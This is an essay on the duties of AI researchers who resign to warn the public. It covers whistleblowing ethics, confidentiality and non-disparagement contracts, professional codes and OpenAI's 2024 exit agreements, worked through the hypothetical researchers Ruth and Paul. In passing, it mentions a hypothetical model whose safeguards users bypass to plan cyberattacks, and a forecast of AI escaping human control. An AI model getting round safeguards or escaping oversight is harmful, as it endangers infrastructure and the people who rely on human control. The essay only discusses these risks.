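# What researchers owe the public, and their former employers, when they leave a company to warn about AI

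## What it means to leave a company and warn about its field

The people who know most about a private AI laboratory's work have usually promised in writing not to discuss it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the strongest AI systems and publish only part of what they learn about them. In recent years some of their researchers have made public departures, meaning they left and publicly gave a concern about the work as a reason. These researchers may owe the public a warning, but they may also owe their former employer silence about much of what prompted the warning.

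In October 2026, two researchers resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work, and colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts. They were worried about a clause that bars them from criticizing the company for life, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, which many had to sign to get the job. Google said it does not plan to enforce the clause once people leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. It has begun dropping the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee replied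 that if nobody can enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate.

These employees wanted to be free to talk about a technology they considered dangerous, and they could want this without thinking that Google had broken a law. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the difference between giving this kind of warning and reporting a crime.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this kind of choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, arguing and organising, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that leads members to put off leaving, and so gives them more time and more reason to speak up.

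When staff leave (exit), management learns that something is wrong but may have to guess what. When they complain (voice), management also learns the reason, but complaining takes more effort and creates more friction for the person who does it. A researcher who resigns and publicly says why is using both. Hirschman saw that this combination makes particular sense when leaving does not get a person away from the problem. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can switch, but a researcher who believes that AI endangers everyone is in just as much danger after resigning, so the choice is between speaking from inside the company and speaking from outside. Leaving frees the researcher from the employer's discipline, though not from the contracts. It also ends access to meetings and unreleased systems, and the field moves so fast that an insider's knowledge is out of date within months.

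An employee may raise concerns inside the company, resign, and then speak publicly. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending a proposal to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. The proposal had gone no further when Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. The employee then resigned and published the essay.

Hirschman originally assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice, unless loyalty makes it painful, and that voice does require sacrifice. He later revised part of this scheme. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 were a reminder that people sometimes find speaking out rewarding in itself. Both halves of the original assumption look doubtful for AI researchers. Leaving can cost them a great deal of money, which is one reason to take them seriously. A resignation may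 be a costly signal, an act that supports a claim of sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to make the sacrifice. But speaking out can also bring attention and standing, so an audience can't judge someone's sincerity just by adding up the sacrifices.

Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited chances of exit can push people into collective action, and that some recent theorists overlook this when they conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa is writing about public goods, and well-paid researchers with rival laboratories bidding for them are not an obvious parallel. Still, the DeepMind staff who organised against their contract while keeping their jobs behaved much as one would expect from Schoppa's argument.

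### Field warnings and employer charges

A whistleblower is a present or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Most scholars start from a narrower definition that doesn't mention danger. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), limited whistleblowing to disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers". By "illegitimate" they meant conduct that exceeds the authority members and society accept the organisation as having. They counted former members as whistleblowers, and they classed whistleblowing as a form of Hirschman's voice. On their account, someone who only wants to change conduct that is legitimate in this sense is dissenting in some other way.

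Near and Miceli also wrote that whether something is illegitimate depends on who is judging it, and people can disagree widely about this in AI. A researcher who thinks no company should build superhuman machines will regard a laboratory's everyday work as illegitimate, even though it is legitimate under most laws. It helps to separate field warnings from employer charges. A field warning is a claim that a whole technology or industry is dangerous, and it need not accuse any one employer of breaking a rule. An employer charge is a claim that a named company did something wrong or broke a commitment.

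Suppose that Ruth and Paul leave the same laboratory. Ruth gives a field warning when she writes that AI systems able to improve themselves will probably escape human control within ten years, and that no company knows how to prevent it. Paul makes an employer charge when he says that in March the laboratory released a model without testing whether it could help with biological weapons, a test that the laboratory's own published policy requires.

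Paul's claim is about a past event, and someone with access to the test logs, the release date and the wording of the policy could probably settle it in a day. Ruth's claim is a forecast, which no file in the laboratory would settle. The relevant evidence is published experiments, the record of existing methods for controlling AI systems, and the arguments of experts who disagree with her. Her years inside give her opinion some weight, since she may have used systems that outsiders have not seen, but a good scientist who never worked there might judge the forecast just as well. It would therefore be a mistake to demand leaked documents from Ruth, or to believe Paul because he is eminent.

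The law treats them differently too. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, examined the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill then before the US Congress. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even if the employer had broken no law. They concluded that it probably wouldn't cover fears of highly speculative future harm or disclosures to the media. Ruth's essay falls into both categories, but she may not need the protection if she gives away no secrets and has signed nothing that forbids criticism.

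Paul's claim is easier to check than Ruth's, but he may be in the worse position. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many whistleblower protections concentrate on violations of law. In their example, which is very close to Paul's case, a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk without breaking any law. Paul also runs a risk that Ruth mostly avoids, because a false statement of fact about a named company can be defamatory.

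Bullock and Arnold considered a harder case, in which a company's routine test shows that its new model, once a user bypasses its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its employees think anyone could get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Even then, they judged it highly uncertain that the company had acted illegally. Under the law in mid-2025, an employee fired after confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might have had no remedy. The bill was meant to cover that employee but would not have covered one who took the results to a newspaper.

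Real statements are harder to classify than Ruth's and Paul's. Geoffrey Hinton mainly warned about the whole field after leaving Google, as did Jacob Coxon after his resignation from Anthropic, which was reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). But a warning that companies are racing recklessly is also partly a complaint about the company the speaker has just left. In February 2026, CNN described a cluster of departures that ranged from complaints about one company to general warnings. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a specific objection to its advertising strategy, while Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter that said "the world is in peril" and referred only vaguely to the company. Often the only workable approach is to consider each claim in a statement separately and ask what would show it to be true.

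### Secrets, criticism and shares

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal specified non-public information. It covers Paul's test logs but not Ruth's forecast if she builds it from published papers. On its own, it doesn't stop either of them from saying they think badly of the company.

Trade-secret law applies whether or not anyone signed an NDA. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for American juries, sets three conditions: the information must not be generally known to, or easy to find out for, others who could profit from it; its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and it must have economic value because it is secret. Facts an employee remembers can qualify, and so can a novel compilation of public information, but skills developed on the job cannot. An unpublished training method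 could easily meet this test. The bare fact that a laboratory skipped a safety check seems less likely to, since a rival gains little by knowing it, though an NDA might cover it anyway.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the criticism is true and rests on public information. Press reports often confuse these clauses with NDAs (an A.V. Club headline called the DeepMind staff "NDA-bound", although they were complaining about non-disparagement). A former employee could keep every secret and still breach a non-disparagement clause with one harsh opinion column, or could breach an NDA by revealing an unreleased product while praising it. Ruth might escape a non-disparagement clause by writing about the industry and naming nobody, but Paul can't make his charge without naming the company.

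AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn in instalments over several years. The part already earned is called vested equity, and anyone who resigns midway loses the unvested rest, whatever they say afterwards. Threatening to take away vested equity is a much stronger measure, and OpenAI's use of that threat in its exit paperwork caused a public controversy in 2024.

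Even vested shares can be hard to turn into money. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so holders generally wait for the company to arrange a sale in which it or outside investors buy at a set price. If the company controls who may take part, former employees can hold valuable shares and still depend on its goodwill to sell them. A stock-market listing reduces that dependence, and CNN reported in February that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing towards one. Critics who hold shares also stand to gain from the company's success. This makes their criticism more credible in one way, since it may cost them money, but it also raises an awkward question about why they still hold the shares.

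### Three duties and five questions

A researcher in Ruth's or Paul's position may have duties to warn, to keep confidences, and to be accurate about what they know and how they know it.

The case for a duty to warn rests on employees having information that the public lacks. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work. They added that the companies have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

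Confidentiality matters for reasons beyond the company's convenience. The employee promised it, and Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, warned that too broad a law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. The signatories of the open letter themselves accepted that people raising concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

Researchers who leave to warn about AI owe accuracy to both the public and their former employer. Besides avoiding falsehoods, they should explain how they know what they claim. Paul should make clear whether he saw the test logs, heard about them from a colleague, or inferred from the release date that nobody could have run the test in time.

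The duties conflict here. If Paul keeps the logs confidential, he has to make his charge without its best evidence or make it too vague for anyone to check. Readers of a vague resignation letter cannot tell whether the writer is keeping a promise, is being tactful, or has nothing specific to report. Ruth's kind of claim is easier to make without breaking a confidence, so the public may well hear more general alarm and fewer specific charges than insiders have in mind.

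Five questions help to compare one case with another.

1. Did the speaker raise the concern inside first? Legal protection often depends on following a set reporting procedure, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. The open letter's signatories agreed to go inside first only once a company offers an adequate anonymous route to its board, to regulators and to an independent body. The question also has less force for a field warning, since Ruth's manager could not have fixed the industry.
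2. What contract applied? An NDA, a non-disparagement clause and no contract at all leave a speaker in very different positions, and a clause that the company says it will not enforce may still keep people quiet.
3. What did the speaker disclose, and to whom? An opinion based on public facts, a confidential fact and a bundle of documents carry different risks, and a regulator can act on things that a social media audience cannot.
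4. What did the speaker lose or keep? Unvested equity and future work in the field belong on one side, and retained shares or a post at a competitor on the other.
5. What followed? The company may change course, retaliate or do nothing, and a legislature may take an interest. Events that come after a warning need not be its effects, and a true warning can be ignored as easily as a false one can lead to a new law.

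## Moral arguments and professional codes on when to speak

Many business ethicists assume that employees need a justification for going public about their firm, because they owe it some loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, Ronald Duska regards employment as an exchange of money for labour, which he considers too limited a relationship to create a duty of loyalty. If Duska is right, Ruth and Paul may speak as freely as anyone else, subject to the promises they have made. On the more common view, they need a reason strong enough to outweigh loyalty. Philosophers disagree more sharply about whether they must speak.

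### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the answer that most later writers start from. He had in mind engineers who know that a product is unsafe, and his main example was the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. Employees are permitted to go public if:

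1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have an obligation to go public only if two more things are true:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
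5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George's conditions concern harm, and they can apply even when no one has broken the law. In a later version, which appears in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, the harm may come from a firm's policy as well as from its product, so his test can cover lawful AI research.

Suppose Ruth now holds a milder view than the one she published earlier, and thinks that her laboratory's work, all of it lawful, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. De George wrote of harm that "will be done", and those words can reasonably cover Ruth's case even though she thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. An aircraft engineer who believed that one flight in ten would crash would not have to keep quiet just because most flights would land safely.

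A 10% risk is serious enough, then, if the estimate is reliable. Unlike the aircraft engineer, who can count failures in tests, Ruth has no past catastrophes to count, so she bases her 10% on arguments, experiments on smaller failures and a fair amount of guesswork. A colleague with the same evidence might say 1% or 40%. It's also unclear how much of the risk her laboratory adds. If its rivals would carry on without it, closing it might only lower the risk from 10% to 9%. Adding one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe is still a great deal of harm, but it is harder to demonstrate than a faulty fuel tank.

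Ruth can easily tell her superiors about the danger, but they may already know about it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Reporting a defect to management makes most sense when management has overlooked it, but Ruth and her managers may agree that the danger exists and disagree about whether to run the risk. She would do better to tell them which project she wants stopped and why.

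It is less clear what exhausting the internal channels would mean for Ruth. The board could delay a model or give the safety team more computing power, and she should ask for such measures before she complains in public that nobody took them. But the board could not halt research at other companies, so asking it to do so before she publishes an essay on the whole field would be a formality.

Much of Ruth's essay may not have to meet De George's conditions. If she argues from published papers, she is doing what any outside scientist may do. The conditions matter for whatever she adds from her inside knowledge of the company.

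She almost certainly lacks the documented evidence that would make speaking out obligatory rather than just permissible, because no document could prove a forecast like hers. She could try to show only that the risk is too high for companies to run without outside scrutiny. An impartial observer might well accept that, but it would not prove that her own company's policy is wrong. Paul has much stronger evidence, since the test logs would probably convince anyone.

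The requirement Ruth most clearly fails is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. One resignation seldom stops a laboratory's work, let alone a whole field's. But this requirement is poorly suited to cases where there is a small chance of averting an enormous harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, and if it is coming, Ruth's statement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting it. The expected saving is 10,000 lives. Ruth has nothing like strong evidence that speaking will work, yet someone who was certain to save 10,000 people by speaking would clearly have a duty to do it.

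Ruth made up the numbers in this calculation, and anyone can arrive at a duty to speak by assuming a large enough disaster. A fair calculation would also include the small chance that her warning makes things worse, for instance by driving careful people out of the most careful company. The calculation gives her a reason to speak, especially if speaking would do her little harm, but it seems too unreliable to oblige her to wreck her career.

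Writers on whistleblowing disagree about whether the harm a whistleblower would suffer should affect the duty to speak. The five conditions as Lee reproduces them don't mention it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, De George does consider the effects on the whistleblower when he asks whether speaking is required. But Bouville, in *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007), complained that De George draws the line between optional and mandatory whistleblowing without reference to the employee. Bouville argued that people who call whistleblowing a duty cannot also call whistleblowers heroes, because a hero does more than duty requires. That isn't quite right, since we call firefighters heroes for doing dangerous things that are their job. He is more persuasive when he asks readers who blame a silent employee whether they would sell their own house and belongings to save strangers.

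### Bok on dissent, loyalty and accusation

De George was mainly concerned with when to speak, while the philosopher Sissela Bok said more about how to do it. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) wrote that whistleblowers sound an alarm "from within the very organization in which they work". She found three elements in whistleblowing (dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation) and attached different duties to each.

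Bok argued that whistleblowers should be accurate because they dissent from people in authority and ask the public to take their side. They should check their facts and judge how serious and imminent the danger is. Because they are breaking with colleagues, they should try less damaging routes first, unless those routes are too slow or too dangerous. Because they accuse identifiable people, fairness requires them to be sure that the accused are the ones responsible and to leave out private matters that the public has no claim to know. Bok thought it fairer to accuse people openly than anonymously, and she wanted whistleblowers to examine their own motives for bias, including resentment and the hope of gain.

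Bok did not count every alarm as whistleblowing. She argued that risks far in the future lack the immediacy that makes an alarm compelling, and are not connected closely enough to particular people to justify accusing anyone. Warning about safety defects in a railway that is carrying passengers qualifies, but warning about possible problems in one still being designed does not. Warnings about machines that nobody has built yet look more like the second case. Ruth is dissenting, but she isn't accusing anybody, or not yet. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, agreed with Bok that dissent is essential to whistleblowing but doubted that accusation distinguishes it, since informers sometimes accuse people too.

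The duty of accuracy applies fully to Ruth. "A 10% risk of catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or the end of humanity, within ten years or within a hundred, and readers can do very little with the figure until she says which she means. She should also make clear that the figure is her judgement, not a measurement. If half of her worry comes from a model that outsiders haven't seen, she should say so, because readers cannot check that half.

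A departing researcher who writes that "the companies are racing recklessly" is partly accusing her own former laboratory, so she should treat it fairly. She ought to mention any release it delayed and give its best argument for continuing development, which is usually that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. She should also disclose any job she has accepted at a competitor and any shares she has kept.

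Ruth's warning of a 10% risk can be judged fairly only by the reasons she had when she gave it. Bouville pointed out that praise and blame depend partly on luck, and that we pity an employee who lost a job over a product that turned out to be perfectly safe. If Ruth's 10% is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe follows and that people remember her as wrong.

### Complicity, and whether leaving ends it

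Michael Davis thought that theories like De George's do not fit actual whistleblowers. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) uses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, as its test case. Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart in 1986, and he later testified to the presidential commission on the disaster. The seven astronauts were already dead by then, so his testimony could not have prevented that harm. Davis added that whistleblowers generally bear much heavier burdens than an ordinary duty to prevent harm would demand, that some expose wrongs that do no harm of the relevant kind, and that they often prevent no harm.

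His alternative is that whistleblowers must speak in order to avoid being complicit in wrongdoing. People are morally required to reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when:

1. what they would reveal comes from their work for an organisation;
2. they are voluntary members of that organisation;
3. they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
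4. they believe that their work for it will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if they stay silent;
5. they are justified in holding those two beliefs, about the wrongdoing and about their contribution; and
6. both beliefs are true.

Davis held that a person could have a duty to speak even if speaking would not stop the wrong. On his account, Boisjoly had to testify because Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about the causes of the accident. Boisjoly had helped prepare his superiors for the commission, and his silence would have let them use his work in the deception.

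Taken literally, Davis's theory releases people from the duty to speak as soon as they resign, because they are no longer members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find it counterintuitive that the theory excludes Edward Snowden and the tobacco scientist Jeffrey Wigand, who had both left. It would also be strange if Paul had a duty to speak on Friday but could escape it by resigning over the weekend. The obvious fix is to require that people were voluntary members when they did the work.

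The remaining question is contribution. Davis wrote about a person's work contributing to a wrong, and Ruth's work can keep contributing after she leaves, even though she adds nothing new to the laboratory's research. The laboratory may still run her code, train models by her methods and employ people she taught. Some of this will fade quickly, since a fast-moving laboratory might replace her code within a year, but a good training method could last much longer.

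Suppose Paul wrote the laboratory's test for biological weapons risks. The company skipped the test in March but still tells customers about it as proof of its caution. Paul's silence allows the company to use his work to support a false assurance, and speaking would remove that support. His position is very close to Boisjoly's. Now suppose Ruth invented a method that made training 20% cheaper. The laboratory will keep using it whether or not she publishes her essay, so her warning doesn't withdraw her contribution. She may have a duty to make amends, but she could do that without a public warning, and working on safety elsewhere or advising a regulator might do more good.

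Complicity explains something De George's theory leaves out. Ruth seems to owe the public more than an outside scientist who shares her opinion and has the same chance of preventing the harm, because Ruth helped build the system.

It is harder to settle whether Ruth's laboratory is engaged in serious wrongdoing. One can argue that exposing billions of people to a 10% risk without their agreement is wrong even if nothing happens, just as drunk driving is wrong even when no one is hurt. The company might reply that others would build the same systems with less care, so its work lowers the total risk. If that is true, the charge of wrongdoing is much weaker, and so is the charge that Ruth was complicit. Davis required the employee's beliefs to be true as well as justified, so Ruth's duty depends on a disputed fact that she cannot check, and in practice she can act only on what she has good reason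 to believe.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defended the older view, arguing that Davis's objections rest on misunderstandings of it or on misreadings of model cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. His main complaint was that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when a company loses its reputation and its staff lose their jobs as a result. The public has a reason to accept those losses in exchange for information about danger, but little reason to accept them to keep an engineer's conscience clean. Kline seems right about why other people should want Ruth and Paul to speak, but this doesn't show that Davis was wrong about why Paul in particular should speak.

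### Whether a promise of silence still holds

If Paul has a duty to speak, it conflicts with the confidentiality agreement he signed. Candice Delmas, writing about government secrets, rejected the idea that people must keep every promise they freely made, whatever its content. In her example, from the television series *The Sopranos*, a gangster who promises his boss to keep quiet about a murder is not morally bound to do so. She argued that even when a promise of secrecy is morally binding, other duties may outweigh it.

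A promise of confidentiality to an AI company protects mostly innocent things, such as model designs, customers' data and unfinished research, which the company shared because the employee promised to keep them private. That makes it very different from a promise to a murderer. Someone who wants to break it needs to show more than that breaking a promise is sometimes justified.

One such argument is that nobody foresaw the danger when the employee signed. Most promises have unspoken limits. If you promise to keep a friend's secret before hearing it, you should keep quiet about a surprise party, but you needn't if the secret is that your friend has left a gas tap open in a block of flats. Similarly, when Paul promised to protect the laboratory's trade secrets, he could reasonably assume that he wasn't promising to hide a skipped safety test. He might have refused the job if the company had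 asked him outright to promise that.

This argument works less well for Ruth. Many people join AI laboratories already believing that the technology may be catastrophic, and some join for that reason. If she believed on her first day that the risk was 10%, she cannot say that the danger surprised her. She may not have foreseen something more specific, such as the laboratory cutting its safety team or a new model behaving much worse than she expected. But a general danger that she knew about when she signed doesn't release her from her promise. She could still argue that she was wrong to make the promise, but that is a different argument, and she would have to take responsibility for the mistake.

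Delmas also considered a stronger defence of secrecy, based on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some duties are "exclusionary". Such duties give people a reason to act and also a reason not to weigh the considerations on the other side. If confidentiality is one of them, Paul shouldn't be balancing at all. This defence has some force, because a company will tell its safety staff very little if it thinks they will keep reconsidering whether to stay silent, and they will then catch fewer problems. But a promise can exclude the ordinary drawbacks of silence, such as a journalist's disappointment or a competitor's curiosity, and still allow people to weigh the lives at stake.

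Delmas also replied with an argument from Kimberley Brownlee, who holds that a job's formal rules never fully capture the moral responsibilities that justify having the job, and that when the two conflict, people should generally follow the responsibilities. A safety researcher's job exists to keep people safe, and confidentiality is one of its rules. Applied too readily, the argument would let employees ignore any rule they think unhelpful. Delmas admitted that she had outlined Brownlee's case without arguing for it. She claimed only that breaking a duty of secrecy may sometimes be justified.

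If Paul does break his promise, the promise should still limit how he does it. For government leaks in a democracy, Delmas required that the secret concern serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate, that the leaker try lawful routes first unless they would be useless, and that the leaker take serious precautions against harm. Paul could meet similar conditions by showing a regulator the few pages of the log that prove his charge, but not by posting the whole folder online, where other pages might explain how to get dangerous biological advice out of the model.

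Ruth's confidentiality agreement leaves her free to give her opinions, because she never promised to pretend that everything is fine. But some ways of stating an opinion also reveal confidential facts. If she says "I think the risk is 10%," she reveals almost nothing, whereas "I thought the risk was 2% until I saw the model they are releasing in June" reveals a release date and something about what the model can do. She can usually keep to the first kind of statement, though it makes her less convincing.

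A non-disparagement clause covers opinions, but her moral duty to honor it is weaker. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but much less of one in stopping true criticism that reveals none of them. The duty is weaker still if the company got her to sign by threatening her vested equity.

### Staying or leaving

A researcher who believes the work is dangerous has to decide whether to stay. Some of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic agreed with his warning and stayed.

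One reason to stay is influence. Ruth may be in the room when the laboratory decides whether to delay a release, and she can point to results that outsiders have never seen. After she leaves, she can only write about the decision. The best reply is that people who are well paid for their influence overrate it. They may give way on one release to keep their standing for the next, then give way again. The company can also cite its worried researchers as evidence that it takes safety seriously, so Ruth may add more to its credibility than she gains in influence. If she can't name one decision in the past year that went differently because of her, she should doubt that she is staying for the influence.

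Another reason to stay is that someone less careful might take her place. Suppose Ruth catches eight out of ten serious faults before a model's release, and her successor would catch six. If she leaves, two more faults in every ten get through. But the same reasoning would excuse taking almost any job, since there is nearly always somebody worse who would do it. The argument also depends on the job. If Ruth spends most of her week making training faster, a less able successor would slow the laboratory down, which she would consider an improvement. The argument is good for safety work but poor for building more powerful systems, and many researchers do some of each.

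One argument for leaving is that it ends a person's complicity in work they think is wrong. It also deprives the laboratory of a scarce skill and lets the person speak without a manager's approval. Harris and colleagues write in an engineering ethics textbook, quoted by Bouville, that protest is often "most effective if one has already resigned from the organization". The computer scientist David Parnas did this in 1985, when he resigned from an American advisory panel on missile defence and published his reasons. Bouville wrote that if the textbook's advice is right, an engineer can only choose between total self-sacrifice and a partial self-sacrifice that achieves nothing.

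The strongest argument against leaving is that if the most worried people resign, the least worried people decide what to release. This matters more if many researchers reason this way, because a company can easily replace one careful person but may find it much harder to replace twenty. However, twenty people who threaten to leave together have some power over the company, most of which they would give up if each privately resolved to stay.

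On De George's approach, quiet influence is as good as a public warning if it prevents as much harm. Davis would give Ruth less credit for it, because in his view she has a duty to speak publicly as long as she stays at the laboratory, believes it is doing serious wrong and contributes to that wrong. Helpful remarks in meetings do not fulfill that duty.

What a researcher does in her job should probably decide whether she stays. The case for staying is strong if she can block a release and weak if her main achievement is cheaper training. In either position, she could guard against self-deception by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that had failed the laboratory's own safety test, and giving the note to a friend.

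### What the professional codes require

Professional codes record what large bodies of engineers and computer scientists have agreed to expect of one another, though they can't settle these arguments. Three are relevant here. The Association for Computing Machinery wrote its code for computing professionals (ACM, 2018). The other two come from IEEE, an international society of electrical, electronic and computer engineers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body with strong ties to licensed engineering.

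| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public | Report signs of risk that might result in harm; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing "may be necessary" | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Hold public safety paramount; if someone overrules your judgement and this endangers life or property, notify the employer and any appropriate authority |
| An employer's confidences | Keep them, except evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, which may go only to appropriate authorities | No specific rule | Keep those of present and former employers, unless they consent or the law or the code provides otherwise |
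| Public statements | Make no deliberately false or misleading claims; be open about conflicts of interest | Be honest and realistic, relying on available data; disclose conflicts of interest | Be objective and truthful; include relevant information; identify any interested party who is paying |

ACM and IEEE members have to report or disclose things that "might" cause harm, so a member who believes there is a 10% risk of disaster cannot excuse silence by saying that disaster is unlikely. The older wording of IEEE's *Code of Ethics* already required prompt disclosure. The newer wording, which appears in LearnLearn's *Professionalism in the world of IT*, adds that members should hold public safety "paramount". IEEE does not specify who should receive the disclosure. The NSPE rule about overruled judgement fits an engineer who refuses to approve a particular design better than it fits Ruth,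 whose managers may never have overruled her on anything specific.

ACM's code addresses AI more directly. ACM members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Most of the code sets out what members "should" do, but they "must" report to "appropriate parties" any issues that might result in major risk.

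ACM allows members to disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities when it is evidence of a breach of the code, even if nobody has broken the law. Deploying an unpredictable system without reassessing it would be such a breach. Paul's case is even simpler, because ACM also makes an exception for evidence that someone violated the organisation's own rules, and his laboratory ignored its published policy. The exception would cover disclosure to a regulator but not to a newspaper, and members should still consider whether any disclosure is consistent with the rest of the code. ACM warns that reporting risks in a "capricious or misguided" way can itself do harm.

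Only the NSPE rule on confidences explicitly mentions former employers, but the ACM code sets no end date on confidentiality, so its members can hardly assume that the duty ends when they resign. The duty to report danger can also outlast a job. In an engineering case that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, a company hires an engineer called Doe to study the waste its factory discharges into a body of water. Doe finds that the discharge will break the legal standard and tells the company, which pays him in full, ends his contract and instructs him not to write a report. He later learns that the company has told a public hearing that it meets the standard. The reviewing board decided that Doe had a duty to report his findings to the authority. Like Paul, he had a measurement, a standard to compare it with and an official body to tell.

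NSPE reached a similar conclusion about an engineer who testified as an expert about a company's product while under confidentiality agreements with that company. It said the engineer could testify if competent, truthful and objective, and if the testimony did not break those agreements. Genuine concerns about consumer safety should go to a government agency. This is often difficult for an AI researcher because no agency is clearly responsible for the danger.

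An "objective" statement can be strongly worded. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2014) published a discussion of "sensationalist" language in testimony, in which a commentator named Perdon worried that advice to avoid such language may owe more to self-interest than to accuracy, because plain speaking upsets clients. If there is a toxic sea of sludge offshore, an accurate description will sound sensational. By the same reasoning, Ruth may write that she sees a one in ten chance of a disaster that kills a great many people, if that is her considered view, but not that everyone is going to die.

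All three societies bind only their own members, and an AI researcher need not belong to any of them. ACM normally requires complaints to be filed within 180 days of the alleged violation. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals in between. If a case reaches a full hearing of ACM's council, three quarters of the members must agree on any sanction. ACM also considers it a violation of the code to retaliate against someone who reports a suspected violation in good faith. That might make a manager who belongs to ACM hesitate, but it cannot bind a laboratory.

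IEEE's powers are similar. Its bylaws (2022) provide for censure, suspension and expulsion, and according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, a review committee examines complaints and gathers information from the people involved. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension of a senior member, though under a part of the code on the treatment of other people, not on danger to the public. NSPE's ethics board publishes advisory opinions, while the state licensing boards, which have their own rules, hold the real power over American engineers.

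AI researchers don't need a licence, so a researcher expelled from ACM could keep training models, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising. Most of the leading machine learning conferences are not run by ACM either. The codes also give a departing employee no defence against a lawsuit, because any defence depends on contracts and statutes. They are most useful to someone in Paul's position before he leaves, when he can tell his manager that the profession already expects him to report a skipped safety test.

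## Contracts that restrict what former employees say

AI companies usually have employees sign one set of papers when they join and give them another when they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's joining papers contained a condition that threatened departing employees with a large financial loss if they refused to sign the exit papers. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained many of the documents and reported on them that month, and OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of her first story.

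### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that gives the holder a share of the company's future profits. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. When they joined, they signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, the company could cancel all their units, including the vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Companies often ask for one, and few new employees seem to have given the condition much thought.

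Departing employees received a separation letter that repeated the condition. People with vested units had to "sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to an excerpt of Piper's reporting posted by Hasnain, a blogger. But the agreement OpenAI then offered did much more than release claims. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage from Piper in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose every vested unit, Piper wrote in a paragraph that the programmer Simon Willison republished.

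When they joined, employees agreed to sign a document they had not yet seen. A reasonable person would have expected it to cover lawsuits, but someone in Ruth's position would have learned only in her last days at the company that it also covered opinion columns.

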